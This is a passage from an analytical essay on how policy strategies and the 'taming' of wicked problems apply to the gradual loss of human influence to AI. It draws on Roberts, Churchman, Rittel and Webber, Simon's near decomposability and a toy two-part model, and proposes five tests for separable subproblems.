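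Competition fits AI least well of the three strategies. In Roberts's competitive strategy, parties fight for the power to define a problem, whereas AI developers mostly fight for customers. The two overlap, because a company that sells AI to half the economy will have a large say in how much people supervise it. Governments also compete. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, a remark also quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* His Force therefore combines authority at home with competition abroad.

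This rivalry can lead a company to change its promises, as it did at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised the pledge so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This may be backsliding or a sensible refusal to stop while others carry on. Either way, it meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, because a different chief executive would have faced the same rivals.

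The collaborative measures have few participants. In the voluntary White House Accord, Trump and six technology companies agreed on standards by which the companies would police their own technology. No union, consumer group or foreign government signed it, although Ansell and Gash found that leaving out important groups is a common reason collaborations fail. Accords like this may well reduce accidents, but they are unlikely to address a loss of influence by people who had no part in making them.

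Two other efforts might reach further. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress, and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, agreed that they needed to pace it. Slower progress would give workers, courts and legislatures more time to adapt, so it would help against gradual disempowerment even if nobody intended that. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing incidents. Such a channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but human influence may decline slowly without any incident to report.

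The Super Intelligence Force could still widen its definition. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, runs the office in charge of the federal workforce, and it would be hard to write a report on opportunities and risks without covering jobs. But job losses are only one part of gradual disempowerment.

### Choosing a strategy changes who has power

Roberts's rule matches a strategy to the distribution of power, which it treats as fixed. This is a reasonable simplification for a water shortage, because the farmers, the developers and the town will probably have about as much power after the dispute as before it. But gradual disempowerment is a change in who has power, so the choice of strategy can make the problem better or worse before anyone has agreed on a remedy.

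Suppose a government applies the rule every ten years while AI takes over more of the economy. At first, companies, unions, ministries and voters can all block one another, so the rule points to competition or collaboration. Thirty years later, a few firms and ministries run most of the important systems, strikes no longer work, and hardly anyone tries to challenge the people in charge. Power is now concentrated and uncontested, so the rule points to authority. The government could follow the rule correctly at every step and end up asking the few people who hold power how to deal with its concentration.

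A defender of Roberts could answer that she only meant to describe which strategies are possible, and that authority would be the only one left by then. This is true, but then the choice has to happen earlier, while several strategies are still possible. At that stage it also matters who will have power once the strategy has run its course and whether anyone could make them give it up, and her three questions leave this out.

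#### Would authority concentrate power further?

A regulator strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies would itself be very powerful. It might also need AI to understand the systems it regulates, and its staff could gradually stop checking the AI's advice. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about the state as a whole.

Authority is the only strategy that can bind every company at once. If each developer would slow down provided the others did, someone has to be able to make the others slow down. Authority can also be temporary and limited. Congress gave the base-closure commissions a narrow task, a set number of rounds and no power to act without political approval. They closed 97 major bases without becoming a lasting power in American government.

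The reply is convincing for narrow tasks but less so for human influence in general, because a base commission finishes when it has produced its list, and nobody can say when people have enough influence. A legislature could give an AI regulator an expiry date and vote on whether to renew it. But Congress could end the base commissions because it still controlled the law and the money. A legislature that relied on AI for most of its own analysis might vote to renew every time, on the advice of systems its members no longer knew how to question.

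#### Would competition speed up the handover to AI?

Competition is most directly connected to the harm. A bank that keeps people in charge of its lending has to pay them and wait for their decisions. If a rival lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, the bank can follow or lose customers, and it makes little difference whether either bank's directors care about human influence.

People who favour competition can fairly point out that the alternative may be worse. Rivals keep one another from becoming entrenched, as Roberts argued, and customers or citizens who dislike one provider can turn to another. In this respect, a world with ten powerful AI companies is safer than a world with one.

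How well competition protects people depends on what the rivals are competing for. A political party needs votes and a union leader needs members, so both have a reason to take people's wishes seriously. An AI company whose customers are mostly other automated companies has much less reason to. Competition for human support therefore preserves far more human influence than competition for market share, but competition for market share seems to be growing faster. It would make sense to protect elections and unions from the effects of AI even while restraining the race between developers.

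#### Is collaboration too slow?

Ansell and Gash advise against collaboration when an agency has to decide quickly, and AI developers release new models every few months. They also observe that parties that expect to gain power are reluctant to bind themselves, which describes the leading developers. They add that scattered groups facing a long-term problem are hard to represent. This applies to gradual disempowerment, which would affect nearly everyone over decades.

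Yet a slow agreement can save time later. Ansell and Gash found that people who had reached a consensus could often carry it out quite rapidly, whereas the losers of a quick decision may go to court. Collaboration also depends on people needing one another. Employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but both may need them less in ten years, so anyone who waits until the problem is undeniable may find that the other side no longer has a reason to negotiate.

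Collaboration has another advantage that the other strategies lack. A forum in which nurses, patients and hospital managers decide what to hand over to AI keeps them in practice at making decisions, whatever they decide, so they are less likely to lose the ability to contest decisions later. The forum is therefore a small part of the remedy itself. This only works if it has real power to decide, because members who are merely consulted don't get that practice.

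There is no good evidence that this can work across a whole economy. The environmental cases were mostly about particular places, such as a forest or a watershed, and all of those in the statistical studies were in Western democracies, where a public authority could delegate. An agreement between hospital staff and managers in one country would not slow down a developer in another.

#### Using authority to make people collaborate

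The Nevada tortoise case suggests a way to combine strategies. The court closed off the alternative to a compromise, which gave the parties a reason to work one out themselves. Ansell and Gash mention the same effect from the threat of regulation, which they call the "shadow of the state".

A legislature could do something similar with AI. For example, it could give employers and unions two years to agree on which decisions must stay with people, and write a strict limit into law that would apply if they failed. The legislature would use its authority to set the deadline and the default, but would not have to decide every case. Employers would have a reason to bargain even if they expected to become more powerful, because the strict limit would take effect if they delayed past the deadline.

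Much would depend on who wrote the default. If the companies did, they would have no reason to bargain, and the unions would be in the same position as the Ontario workers. The threat also has to be believable. A government can make it most easily while AI companies still depend on its courts, contracts and permission to build data centres, and while its ministries could still manage without those companies.

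## How is a wicked problem tamed, and is it wrong to tame only a part?

A law that settled which decisions must stay with people would deal with only part of gradual disempowerment, because it would do little about who owns the machines or how AI changes culture. People who tame a wicked problem accept this kind of limit in return for a task they can finish. The moral objection to taming a problem this way is nearly as old as the term "wicked problem".

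### Carving off a piece

The objection appeared in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a two-page editorial in the journal *Management Science*. Churchman described a recent seminar at which Horst Rittel had proposed the term. He was writing for operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations decide things like how much stock to keep. Rittel had suggested that they tame wicked problems by "carving off" a piece and finding a rational, feasible solution to it, which leaves someone else, presumably a manager, to deal with the rest.

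The same issue of the journal carried an article on mathematical models for controlling water pollution. Such a model can find the cheapest way for the factories along a river to meet a standard of cleanliness. But someone has to choose the standard first, and the factory owners, the anglers and the people downstream may each want a different one. Rittel and Webber later made the same point about the whole field. Its methods start to work only after somebody has made the wicked decisions about which solutions to allow and how to score them.

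Churchman thought that carving off a piece of a wicked problem removes only the warning of harm, so that "the wicked problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He also reported that people sometimes tame a problem by creating good feeling or consensus, so taming does not require a computer model.

### Two lists of methods

Conklin (2001), in *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity*, lists six ways to tame a problem:

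- Fix the definition. A government worried about violence in schools could decide that its problem is how to install metal detectors at every entrance, and resist all attempts to reopen the question.
- Declare the problem solved. A country that the United Nations has told to destroy its weapons of mass destruction can announce that it has done so.
- Choose a measure of success, such as the number of deaths and injuries on school property.
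- Treat the problem as a repeat of an old one, as generals do when they prepare for the last war.
- Give up on finding a good solution, follow orders and hope that someone will fix the faults later.
- Offer only a few options, for example by asking whether to attack Iraq or let terrorists take over the world.

The injury count is an example of how taming can go wrong. Once officials define their problem as lowering the count, violence can move to places where nobody is counting. A school might reduce injuries on its grounds to zero while fights just outside the gates rise sharply. Conklin made this example up, so it does not show how common the danger is.

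Roberts (2018) gives five methods for taming a wicked problem. People can break the problem into smaller pieces or set easier goals. They can allow only a few solutions and control the criteria for choosing among them. They can keep out anyone who would disagree and limit the time and money for the discussion. Finally, they can use a less demanding way of deciding, such as accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one.

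Conklin and Roberts both list shrinking the problem and limiting the options. Conklin's measure of success resembles Roberts's control over the criteria, and giving up on a good solution is an extreme version of setting easier goals. Only Conklin mentions declaring the problem solved and copying an old solution, and only Roberts mentions keeping people out.

Not everything on Conklin's list is really taming. A government that falsely announces it has destroyed its weapons denies that the problem exists without making it any easier to handle, and Head treats denial as a separate strategy.

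### Dividing a problem and shrinking it

Dividing a problem differs from setting easier goals, limiting the options or excluding dissenters, because every part of the problem can still be addressed. The school could take responsibility for its grounds, the police for the surrounding streets and the health service for pupils in distress. Together they would still be trying to stop the violence. If the school instead aimed only to prevent serious injuries, some of the violence would no longer be anyone's concern.

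In practice, dividing a problem into parts easily turns into settling for a lower goal. This happens when the plan still lists work for the school, the police and the health service, but only the school's metal detectors get funded.

Limiting the options leaves the problem the same size but rules out some answers before anyone has considered them. If officials ask parents to choose between metal detectors and guards, parents have no chance to suggest smaller classes.

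Excluding dissenters may do the most damage, because they often know what a plan leaves out. In Tacoma, residents noticed that the analysts' model ignored the jobs at the plant. The agency would have had a worse model if it had kept them out.

### Coping, taming and solving

In *Coping, taming or solving*, Daviter (2017) distinguishes three aims that governments may have when they face a wicked problem. Solving means resolving the whole problem, usually by coordinating many departments or bringing in everyone it affects. Taming means reducing it to something manageable. Coping means accepting that the problem is messy and working on it from several sides at once, correcting mistakes along the way. Daviter uses "coping" more narrowly than Roberts, who applied the word to all three of her original strategies.

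Drug policy shows the difference between taming, solving and coping. A government that criminalizes drugs and leaves the problem to the police has tamed it. Arrests and prison numbers may rise sharply, but Daviter points out that this is little proof of success and may cause new harm. A government that wanted to solve the problem would write one plan for the police, doctors, schools and housing officials. One that wanted to cope might let the police arrest dealers while clinics hand out clean needles, even though the two policies partly conflict.

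Daviter finds that taming is the most widely practised of the three approaches and the least studied. Governments usually fit the problem to their existing departments, asking which office has the most usable expertise rather than what knowledge the problem requires. This lets them act fast, consult fewer people and make one body responsible, but they understand the problem less well because they set aside other views of it without exploring them.

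People often tame a problem without deciding to. Raisio, Puustinen and Vartiainen (2018) observe that people tend to think problems are tamer than they are, or recognise a wicked problem and treat it as tame anyway. Daviter calls accidental taming one of the most common faults of bureaucracies.

Trying to solve the whole problem also has a poor record. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States moved much of its crisis management into one Department of Homeland Security. Studies cited by Daviter found that the focus on terrorism drew money and attention away from other emergencies and left the country less prepared. In Sweden, a reform gave local people more say in managing wildlife, but researchers found that the quality of debate got worse.

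Coping may be the most useful of the three ideas for gradual disempowerment, because it also divides the work but leaves the definitions open. Roberts counts breaking a problem into pieces as taming, but for Daviter it is taming only if each body treats its own definition as settled. Under coping, a labour ministry and an electoral commission could both work on human influence while disagreeing about what it means, and change their minds as they learn.

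However, people can only correct mistakes that they notice. For this reason, some scholars Daviter cites doubt that coping suits wicked problems. Daviter also warns that small adjustments may be unwise when the harm could be irreversible. Both concerns apply to a slow loss of influence. Daviter concludes that no approach is always best.

### From public administration to benefit refusals

Suppose that many people complain that they are losing influence over public administration because software now makes decisions that officials used to make. They disagree about what influence means and how much of it they want. The government responds with a rule that an official must review every refusal of a benefit. It has turned a wicked problem into one that an auditor can check, using the same moves as the school:

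| Move | Violence in schools | Influence over administration |
|---|---|---|
| Take one piece | Violence on school grounds | Refusals of benefits |
| Lower the goal | Fewer injuries | A chance to have a mistake corrected |
| Limit the options | Metal detectors or guards | Review by an official or no review |
| Exclude dissenters | Pupils who say the fights start elsewhere | Claimants who want a say in the rules |
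| Choose a measure | Injuries on the grounds | Share of refusals reviewed |

The rule could do a lot of good. If the software misreads a payslip and refuses a woman help with her rent, an official may notice and correct the mistake. The welfare department knows what it has to do, and anyone can check whether it has done so.

But the rule leaves out most of the original complaint. It does not cover taxes, policing or schools. Within the benefits system, it misses people who received less than they were due and people who gave up on the application form. It also gives nobody a say in who qualifies or whether the department should use the software.

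The harm could also move elsewhere, as the fights moved outside the school gates. The department could leave difficult applications pending for months, or approve them for very small amounts, because neither counts as a refusal. An official with two minutes for each file might agree with the software every time, and the department could still report that it had reviewed 100 percent of refusals.

Rittel and Webber give a reason to worry even if the reviews work well. They argue that any wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of a larger one, so people have to choose the level at which to tackle it. If they aim too high, the problem becomes so general that they can hardly do anything about it, but success at too low a level may make the larger problem harder to deal with. People also tend to see problems below their own level. For example, a police chief asked what is wrong with the police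 will probably request better equipment.

By the same logic, the head of a benefits office would probably ask for more reviewers. Once the office had hired them and organised its work around checking the software, going back to human decisions would be more expensive. Ministers could cite the reviews as a reason to automate other departments. The rule would then have protected thousands of claimants while making it easier to hand more of the administration over to AI.

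### Churchman's moral argument

Churchman would have objected to the rule on principle. His argument has three premises:

1. Solving one part of a wicked problem makes the whole look safer than it is.
2. This deceives people who rely on the solution.
3. Deceiving people about danger is wrong.

He concluded that it is morally wrong to try to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole.

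Whether the whole looks safer depends on what people can see for themselves. Parents who see fights outside the school gates will not be fooled by a low injury count. A gradual loss of influence is harder to see, and an annual report on reviewed refusals may be most of what a legislator knows about it. The premise that the whole looks safer is therefore more convincing for gradual disempowerment than for school violence.

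The claim about deception is more doubtful, because deceiving someone usually means intending to mislead them. An analyst who assumed the manager understood a model's limits was careless at worst. A department has much less of an excuse if it knows its figures give a false impression and benefits from it.

The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true. If nobody can tame the whole of a wicked problem, Churchman's principle forbids every attempt to improve part of it. The woman who was wrongly refused help with her rent would have to go without that help, because a successful appeal might give others a false sense of security. His premises show only that creating the false impression is wrong, so they don't count against a partial solution that misleads nobody.

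Churchman expected management scientists to find his principle ridiculous, because their teachers had told them to take on only feasible problems. He replied that none of those teachers could say what "feasible" meant, since defining it was a wicked problem too. This is a fair criticism of experts who call a problem feasible when it suits their methods, but it does not show that people are wrong to work on the part of a problem they can improve.

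### Is honesty enough?

An analyst who tames only part of a problem can defend the work by telling the manager that the model covers only that part and that the rest of the problem is as dangerous as ever. If the manager then relies too much on the model, the analyst has not deceived anyone.

Churchman suspected that this defence was weak because, as he put it, any con man knows that dishonesty can thrive amid complete frankness. A computer program and months of expensive data collection must give the impression that most of the problem is under control, whatever the analyst says.

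The benefits rule could mislead people in the same way. A minister might explain on the day it starts that it covers only refusals, but few people may remember the explanation as the department publishes its figure of 100 percent every year. Churchman gave no evidence that a spoken warning has so little effect, but it is easy to believe when the warning is given only once.

His rejoinder shows only that a warning may fail, not that nothing could work. By the end of the editorial he had moved from condemning management scientists to asking what they owe the manager. They might only have to protect themselves legally, or they might have to work towards a deep shared understanding of what remains untamed.

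The second standard is much more demanding, but it seems the right one when a solution is impressive enough to hide the rest of the problem. It is harder to meet in government than in a company. Churchman was thinking of an analyst and a manager who can talk in person. With the benefits rule, the people who might be misled include millions of voters who will never meet anyone from the department.

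### Taming too early

Rittel and Webber objected less strongly than Churchman. They thought it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely, which suggests that taming can be acceptable at the right time. They also described part of the planner's skill as "the art of not knowing too early which type of solution to apply".

They held planners to a stricter standard than scientists. No one blames a scientist for publishing a hypothesis that turns out to be false, because science advances by testing hypotheses. But planners are responsible for their mistakes, because other people have to live with the consequences.

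For example, a ministry might write the review rule before talking to any claimants, then discover that most of the harm falls on people who never finish the online form and so never receive a refusal. If it had first spent a few months listening to claimants, it would have written a different rule.

Rittel and Webber did not explain how to tell when the time is right. Waiting is also harmful if the officials who could review the decisions leave in the meantime. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for gradual disempowerment than for a problem that stays much the same while people study it.

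### Does taming fail in the long run?

Conklin also objects on practical grounds, claiming that taming a wicked problem always fails in the long run because the problem comes back in another form or gets worse. He offers no evidence for this, and he was introducing a book about his own method for helping groups work together, so he had an interest in making the alternatives look bad.

The claim is hard to test because he does not say how long the long run is. If a tamed problem has not come back, he can say that it still might, or that it was never wicked. Rittel and Webber noticed the same difficulty in arguments about crime. People who believe that more police reduce crime can explain a rise in crime by saying that it would have risen more without the extra police.

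Roberts gives two examples of problems that became less wicked, smallpox and tobacco. Smallpox left traces on the mummy of an Egyptian pharaoh from about 1150 BC, and for most of the time since, nobody knew what caused it or how to prevent it. Even a well-tested vaccine did not eradicate the disease quickly. By Roberts's figures, there were still more than 50 million cases a year in the 1950s, and it killed two million people in 1967.

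Health workers also had to learn how to use the vaccine. When a pilgrim brought smallpox to Yugoslavia in 1972, the government vaccinated almost the entire population of 18 million. A more efficient method was to isolate the sick, then trace and vaccinate everyone they had met. The World Health Organization certified in December 1979 that the disease was gone.

Roberts credits this success to learning and does not present it as an example of taming. Smallpox may not even have been a wicked problem, because although people lacked knowledge, nearly everyone agreed that the world would be better without the disease. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts* treats wicked and tame as different types of difficulty rather than degrees of one. On that view, smallpox could have been an extremely hard tame problem all along.

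The smallpox eradication campaign looks more like taming if the original problem was poor health in general. Health workers took one disease out of that larger problem and set a clear goal of zero cases. Poor health continued, but smallpox did not return, because the virus infected only people and had no other host to spread from once nobody carried it. Pupils who are kept from fighting at school, by contrast, can still fight across the street.

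Tobacco differs because evidence of harm eventually settled most of the argument about the problem, without anyone having to separate out a small part of it. It therefore shows that problems can become less wicked without taming, but not whether taming lasts.

Conklin's own discussion of the Moon landing is better evidence against his claim. He thought the project had a lot of wickedness in it, but also a fixed goal and a clear finish. President Kennedy had presented it as an answer to the Soviet lead in space. The Americans took one achievable task out of a much larger rivalry and completed it in 1969, and nothing has undone the landing since. The rivalry continued for another two decades.

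So a tamed part can stay solved while the larger problem continues. Conklin's warning applies to anyone who expects a metal detector to end youth violence, but it is wrong as a general rule about partial solutions. The benefits rule could go on correcting mistakes for decades even if people kept losing influence everywhere else.

### Transparent taming

"Transparent taming" is meant to keep the advantages of a partial solution without the deception. Leaders treat a wicked problem as if it were tame, but they tell everyone involved that they are simplifying it on purpose and that the solution is temporary, a way to make progress until they can deal with the problem more fully.

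This answers some of the objections. People who know that a plan covers only one piece of a problem can look for side effects and doubt anyone who claims to have solved the whole. A temporary rule also commits the government to less, which helps if it has acted too early. Under the benefits rule, for instance, the department could publish the number of pending applications next to its review figures and say that it will reconsider the rule in three years.

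But appealing to transparency mostly repeats the honesty defence, and Churchman's rejoinder still applies. The promise to return to the problem is new to the argument, but it is easy to break. After three years the department will have trained reviewers, bought software and grown used to reporting success, so it will have good reasons to leave things as they are. The people most likely to remind it of the promise are those the rule left out, such as claimants whose applications are still pending. If the department has also kept them out of the discussion, they will have little chance to hold it to its promise.

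## When can one part of a problem be separated from the rest?

A benefits office can take on reviewing refusals only if it can do so without first fixing taxes, policing and schools. Whether it can do so depends on how strongly and how soon those matters affect the office. Herbert Simon, an American economist who helped found the field of AI, studied the general form of this question in the early 1960s.

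*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much work dividing a problem can save. The safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only try complete combinations should expect to need about 50 billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500, because he can solve the dials one at a time. This method depends on every dial giving its own signal and on being able to turn one dial without moving the others, and social problems often meet neither condition.

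### Simon's building

Simon was interested in systems that closely resemble the faulty safe. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect one another so weakly that people can study each part's short-term behavior separately.

His main example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his figures, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100, and between cubicles in different rooms at a rate of 1 or 2. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the temperatures within each room have evened out, but some rooms are still much warmer than others. After a few days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

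We can therefore predict the temperature in one room this afternoon without measuring the other rooms. Predicting next week's temperature requires measurements from every room, but one thermometer in each is enough because the differences between cubicles will have disappeared by then. Simon concluded that the same is true of nearly decomposable systems in general. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other parts only through their overall condition.

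The proof is in Simon and Ando (1961), *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, which used it to justify economists' habit of studying one market while ignoring its weak links to others. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows how the accuracy of this approximation depends on the strongest coupling between the groups and on the make-up of the groups themselves. Whether a link is weak enough to ignore is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who separates a part should say how large an error they can accept.

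Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought many real ones are. Most people in an organisation deal with a few colleagues, so the boundaries between departments work much like the walls between rooms. In an economy, the price of a product depends mainly on the prices of a few other products.

Simon made one exception, household consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. This exception makes gradual disempowerment harder to divide into parts, because AI would affect the economy partly through consumption. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, and that around 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI takes over much of that labour, the loss will spread beyond the industries where it starts, because people without wages buy less of everything.

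### Systems without a short run

Andersson and Törnberg (2018), in *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity*, use the structure of a system to explain why Simon's method works on some problems and fails on others. They distinguish three kinds of system:

- A complicated system, such as a car or a computer, has many different parts with different jobs. None of the parts has interests of its own, and the exhaust never competes with the engine. An engineer can improve one component while knowing little about the rest.
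- A complex system, such as traffic or a shoal of fish, has many similar parts that interact freely. Jams and other patterns can be surprising, but researchers can often simulate them because the parts are so alike.
- A wicked system, such as a large society, combines the two. Its parts are as varied as those of a machine and interact as freely as fish. They also have their own aims and keep inventing new ways to compete, so neither kind of simplification works for long.

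Roberts judged wickedness by how much people disagree, so a danger nobody had noticed would count as simple. Andersson and Törnberg's account avoids this weakness, because under it a society can have a wicked structure even when everyone agrees.

Their main point about separation is that it depends on timescale. A traffic researcher can study a city over minutes or hours because the roads, vehicles and rules stay the same that long. Over decades all three change, and the old model no longer applies. In a wicked system, the things people want to study and the conditions around them tend to change at similar speeds, so there may be no period long enough to be useful but short enough for those conditions to stay the same.

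Andersson and Törnberg also criticise Simon's treatment of messy problems. Simon described how a navy could design a battleship by dividing the work among specialists and revising the plan as they learned more. Andersson and Törnberg accept that this could produce a fine battleship. But the navy presumably wanted the ship in order to rule the seas, and that problem, unlike the design problem, is not separable, because success depends on what rival navies build in reply.

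Their account is a conceptual map, and they concede that people will argue about where to place examples on it. They did not measure the links in any society. They do not say that separation is always impossible, since they expect useful regularities in features that change slowly or have become locked in. Organisations can hold their parts together for a time by monitoring, rewarding and negotiating with the people in them, but this is expensive and sometimes fails.

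For a benefits office, the short run lasts as long as the law, the staff and the software stay roughly the same. The software will probably change first. A review rule written for software that scores application forms may soon have to cover software that interviews claimants and advises ministers on who should qualify.

Paul Cilliers raised a different objection in his introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*. He admired the paper but thought Simon "a little optimistic" in hoping that links that cut across a system's main divisions would matter less. Those links are nonlinear, so doubling a cause need not double its effect, and Cilliers thought this made it hard to generalize about their effects. The objection is a good one, but nonlinearity does not always ruin the approximation. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns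 to Scale*, Fisher (1963) found that similar long-run results hold for one class of nonlinear systems, a model of prices. Nobody has shown that the links between an economy and a state belong to such a class.

### A model with two parts

A small model illustrates how links between parts can prevent a recovery that would succeed in each part alone. All its numbers are invented, and it is not a forecast.

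Let x be the loss of human influence in the economy and y the loss in the state, both measured in points from where people stand today. The losses change over time as follows:

dx/dt = −ax + by

dy/dt = −cy + d·x

The constants a and c are the rates at which each part would recover if left alone. The economy might recover because displaced workers find new jobs, and the state because voters remove a government that ignores them. The constant b measures how strongly a loss in the state adds to the loss in the economy, and d measures the reverse effect. (The d in front of x is a constant, unrelated to the d in dx/dt.) Kulveit and colleagues argue that such links exist and make matters worse, but they do not estimate a, b, c or d.

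Suppose the loss in the state is held at 10 points. The loss in the economy then settles at 10 × b/a, where recovery balances the damage coming from the state. An economic loss of that size would sustain a loss in the state of 10 × bd/(ac). If ac is greater than bd, this is less than 10 points, so the losses shrink with each trip round the loop and both parts recover. If bd is greater, the losses grow, even though each part would have recovered by itself.

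The table gives the results for five cases. In all of them, the state's own recovery rate, c, is 1 per year, and the links b and d are equal. Each case has two rates because the model combines two patterns of change, and the higher rate determines the long-run outcome.

| Economy's recovery rate (a) | Links (b and d) | Rates of change per year | What happens to the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 and −1 | They fade separately |
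| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 and −1.2 | They fade a little more slowly |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 and −2.5 | They double about every 1.4 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.08 and −3.08 | They double about every 8.5 years |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.2 and −3.8 | They halve about every 3.5 years |

With links of 0.2, the system behaves like Simon's building. If the economy starts with a loss of 10 points and the state with none, the economy's loss after a year is 3.8 points. Without the links it would be 3.7, so an economist who ignored the state would hardly notice the mistake.

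With links of 1.5, ignoring the state is a serious mistake, but it takes a while to show. The economy's loss falls to about 7.8 points after six months, then rises, and is back above 10 after about 16 months. An official who watched only the economy would report progress for the first six months, even though the state's loss rose from zero to about 5 points in that time.

Now suppose the government acts on the economy alone, perhaps by paying for retraining, and doubles the economy's recovery rate from 1 to 2. Growth in the losses slows from 0.5 to about 0.08 a year. After such a big improvement, the government might reasonably believe it had solved the problem, but the losses are still growing. Action on one part can therefore look like a success and still be too weak.

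If the government raises the rate above 2.25, say to 3, both parts recover, even though it has done nothing about the state directly. This goes against Conklin's claim that taming always fails in the long run, since strong enough action on one part can rescue the whole. The government could also achieve this by leaving the recovery rates at 1 and cutting the link d from 1.5 to below about 0.67, for example by limiting how much companies can spend on politics.

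### What the model leaves out

The model's least realistic feature is that its constants never change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI adviser some of the time and otherwise acts as they would have without it. They follow it more often as they use it more, and less often as they use it less. If the links between the economy and the state grew in a similar way, a stable system could become unstable without any new shock. The recovery rates could also change, rising if people organised to resist, as Jedlička expects, and falling if people lost practice at making decisions.

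The model also leaves out culture. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), the whole decline starts there, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its evidence is mostly about social media, so the claim that culture comes first is speculative. But adding any third part can change the outcome. Suppose that three parts each recover at a rate of 1 a year and that every link between them has a strength of 0.6. Any two of them would recover together at a rate of 0.4 a year, but the losses in all three together would grow at a rate of 0.2 a year. Checking the parts in pairs would miss this, much as supervisors can miss a danger to the banking system by examining banks one at a time.

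People can disagree about which parts to use. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) divides the problem into people's capacity to think, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models. When people hand over more of their thinking to AI, they lose some of that capacity and produce worse data, and the models that depend on the data get worse too. An institution that looked stable when divided into economy and state might not look stable when divided this way.

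The model also omits continuing pressure. Its losses start with a single shock, whereas AI would presumably keep replacing people year after year. Under steady pressure, even weakly linked losses would level off instead of fading to nothing.

The model also understates the danger of delay. In the model, raising the economy's recovery rate to 3 works as well after thirty years as it does today, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) lists two features of wicked systems that would make waiting more dangerous: lock-in, where early decisions close off later options, and tipping points, where a small change sets off a large and abrupt one. The two lessons about weak and strong action do not depend on the exact numbers, but the model cannot show how long anyone has to act.

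### Five tests for a subproblem

A subproblem is a part of a larger problem with its own definition, measure and responsible body. Five questions help to decide whether a part can safely become one:

1. Do the people affected agree that this particular thing is harmful?
2. Can outsiders observe whether the harm is getting better or worse?
3. Does some body have the power to act on it?
4. Are its links to other problems weak, or slow enough for that body to notice trouble and respond?
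5. Can the body undo its mistakes?

Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, describes a problem that does well on these tests. A wind farm operator wants to point the turbines to produce as much energy as possible. The goal is clear, the operator can measure the output and turn a turbine back, and the effects on everything else are small. Her example covers agreement, measurement, coupling and reversibility, though she used it to show where standard AI methods carry little risk.

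The need for a body able to act comes from Levin and colleagues, whom Pérez-Ortiz cites. They count weak central authority among the marks of a "super-wicked" problem. Rittel and Webber's properties support the tests of agreement, measurement and reversibility. Simon's distinction between the short and the long run is the reason for accepting links that are strong but slow. The checklist is a synthesis of their work. None of these writers combined the five tests or used them to choose parts of gradual disempowerment, and nobody has yet tried the checklist.

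A part of a problem can pass the agreement test even if people never agree on the whole. People who disagree about what human influence means may still agree that a welfare office should not refuse someone because a program misread a payslip. But one group's clear goal may threaten another group. Conservationists use cameras and AI to catch poachers, and the technology works as intended. The cameras also record people who live nearby, who may object to being watched or depend on hunting for food.

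A subproblem can pass every test except coupling and still go badly wrong. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which driverless technology cut a car's operating emissions by an average of 21 percent. That is a success for each car, but when travel gets easier, people accept longer commutes and give up public transport, and the cars make some trips empty. Estimates of the increase in household driving range from 2 to 47 percent. Once researchers include manufacturing, new infrastructure and the additional driving, driverless electric cars may emit about 8 percent more than electric cars with drivers.

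Coupling is also the hardest of the five to judge. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) proposes a method that starts by sorting the links in a network into bands by strength. The analyst finds the groups that the strongest links hold together, then treats each group as a single unit and looks at the weaker links between them. Yang used this method to trace how a price increase spreads from one industry to others. The analyst sets the cut-offs between bands based mostly on knowledge of the subject and the accuracy needed, so two competent analysts could draw the boundaries differently.

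Yang's method also covers only one type of link at a time. A ministry and an AI company might look almost unconnected on a chart of payments, because the ministry spends little on the company's software. A chart of who advises whom could show that most of the ministry's decisions pass through the company. Anyone applying the coupling test would need to check several kinds of link and take the strongest result seriously.

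The tests also depend on one another. In the two-part model, links of 1.5 were too strong for a recovery rate of 2 but not for a rate of 3, so a powerful body can manage a part that would overwhelm a weak one. Reversibility matters most when people are unsure about the coupling. If a city allows driverless taxis for two years and traffic gets worse, it can withdraw the permits, provided it has kept its buses running.

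## Can automated decisions be brought under control one domain at a time?

Automated decisions are one of the easier parts of gradual disempowerment to separate from the rest, because a decision such as a refused loan or a dismissal affects an identifiable person who can complain about it. Governments have mostly regulated these decisions one domain at a time, with different rules for public benefits, credit, hiring and dismissal.

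Software makes some of these decisions alone, as when a lender's program rejects a loan application. In other cases it recommends a decision, and an official or manager approves it. Laws usually treat the first kind more strictly, but the two kinds differ little in practice if the official or manager approves every recommendation after a glance.

### Public benefits

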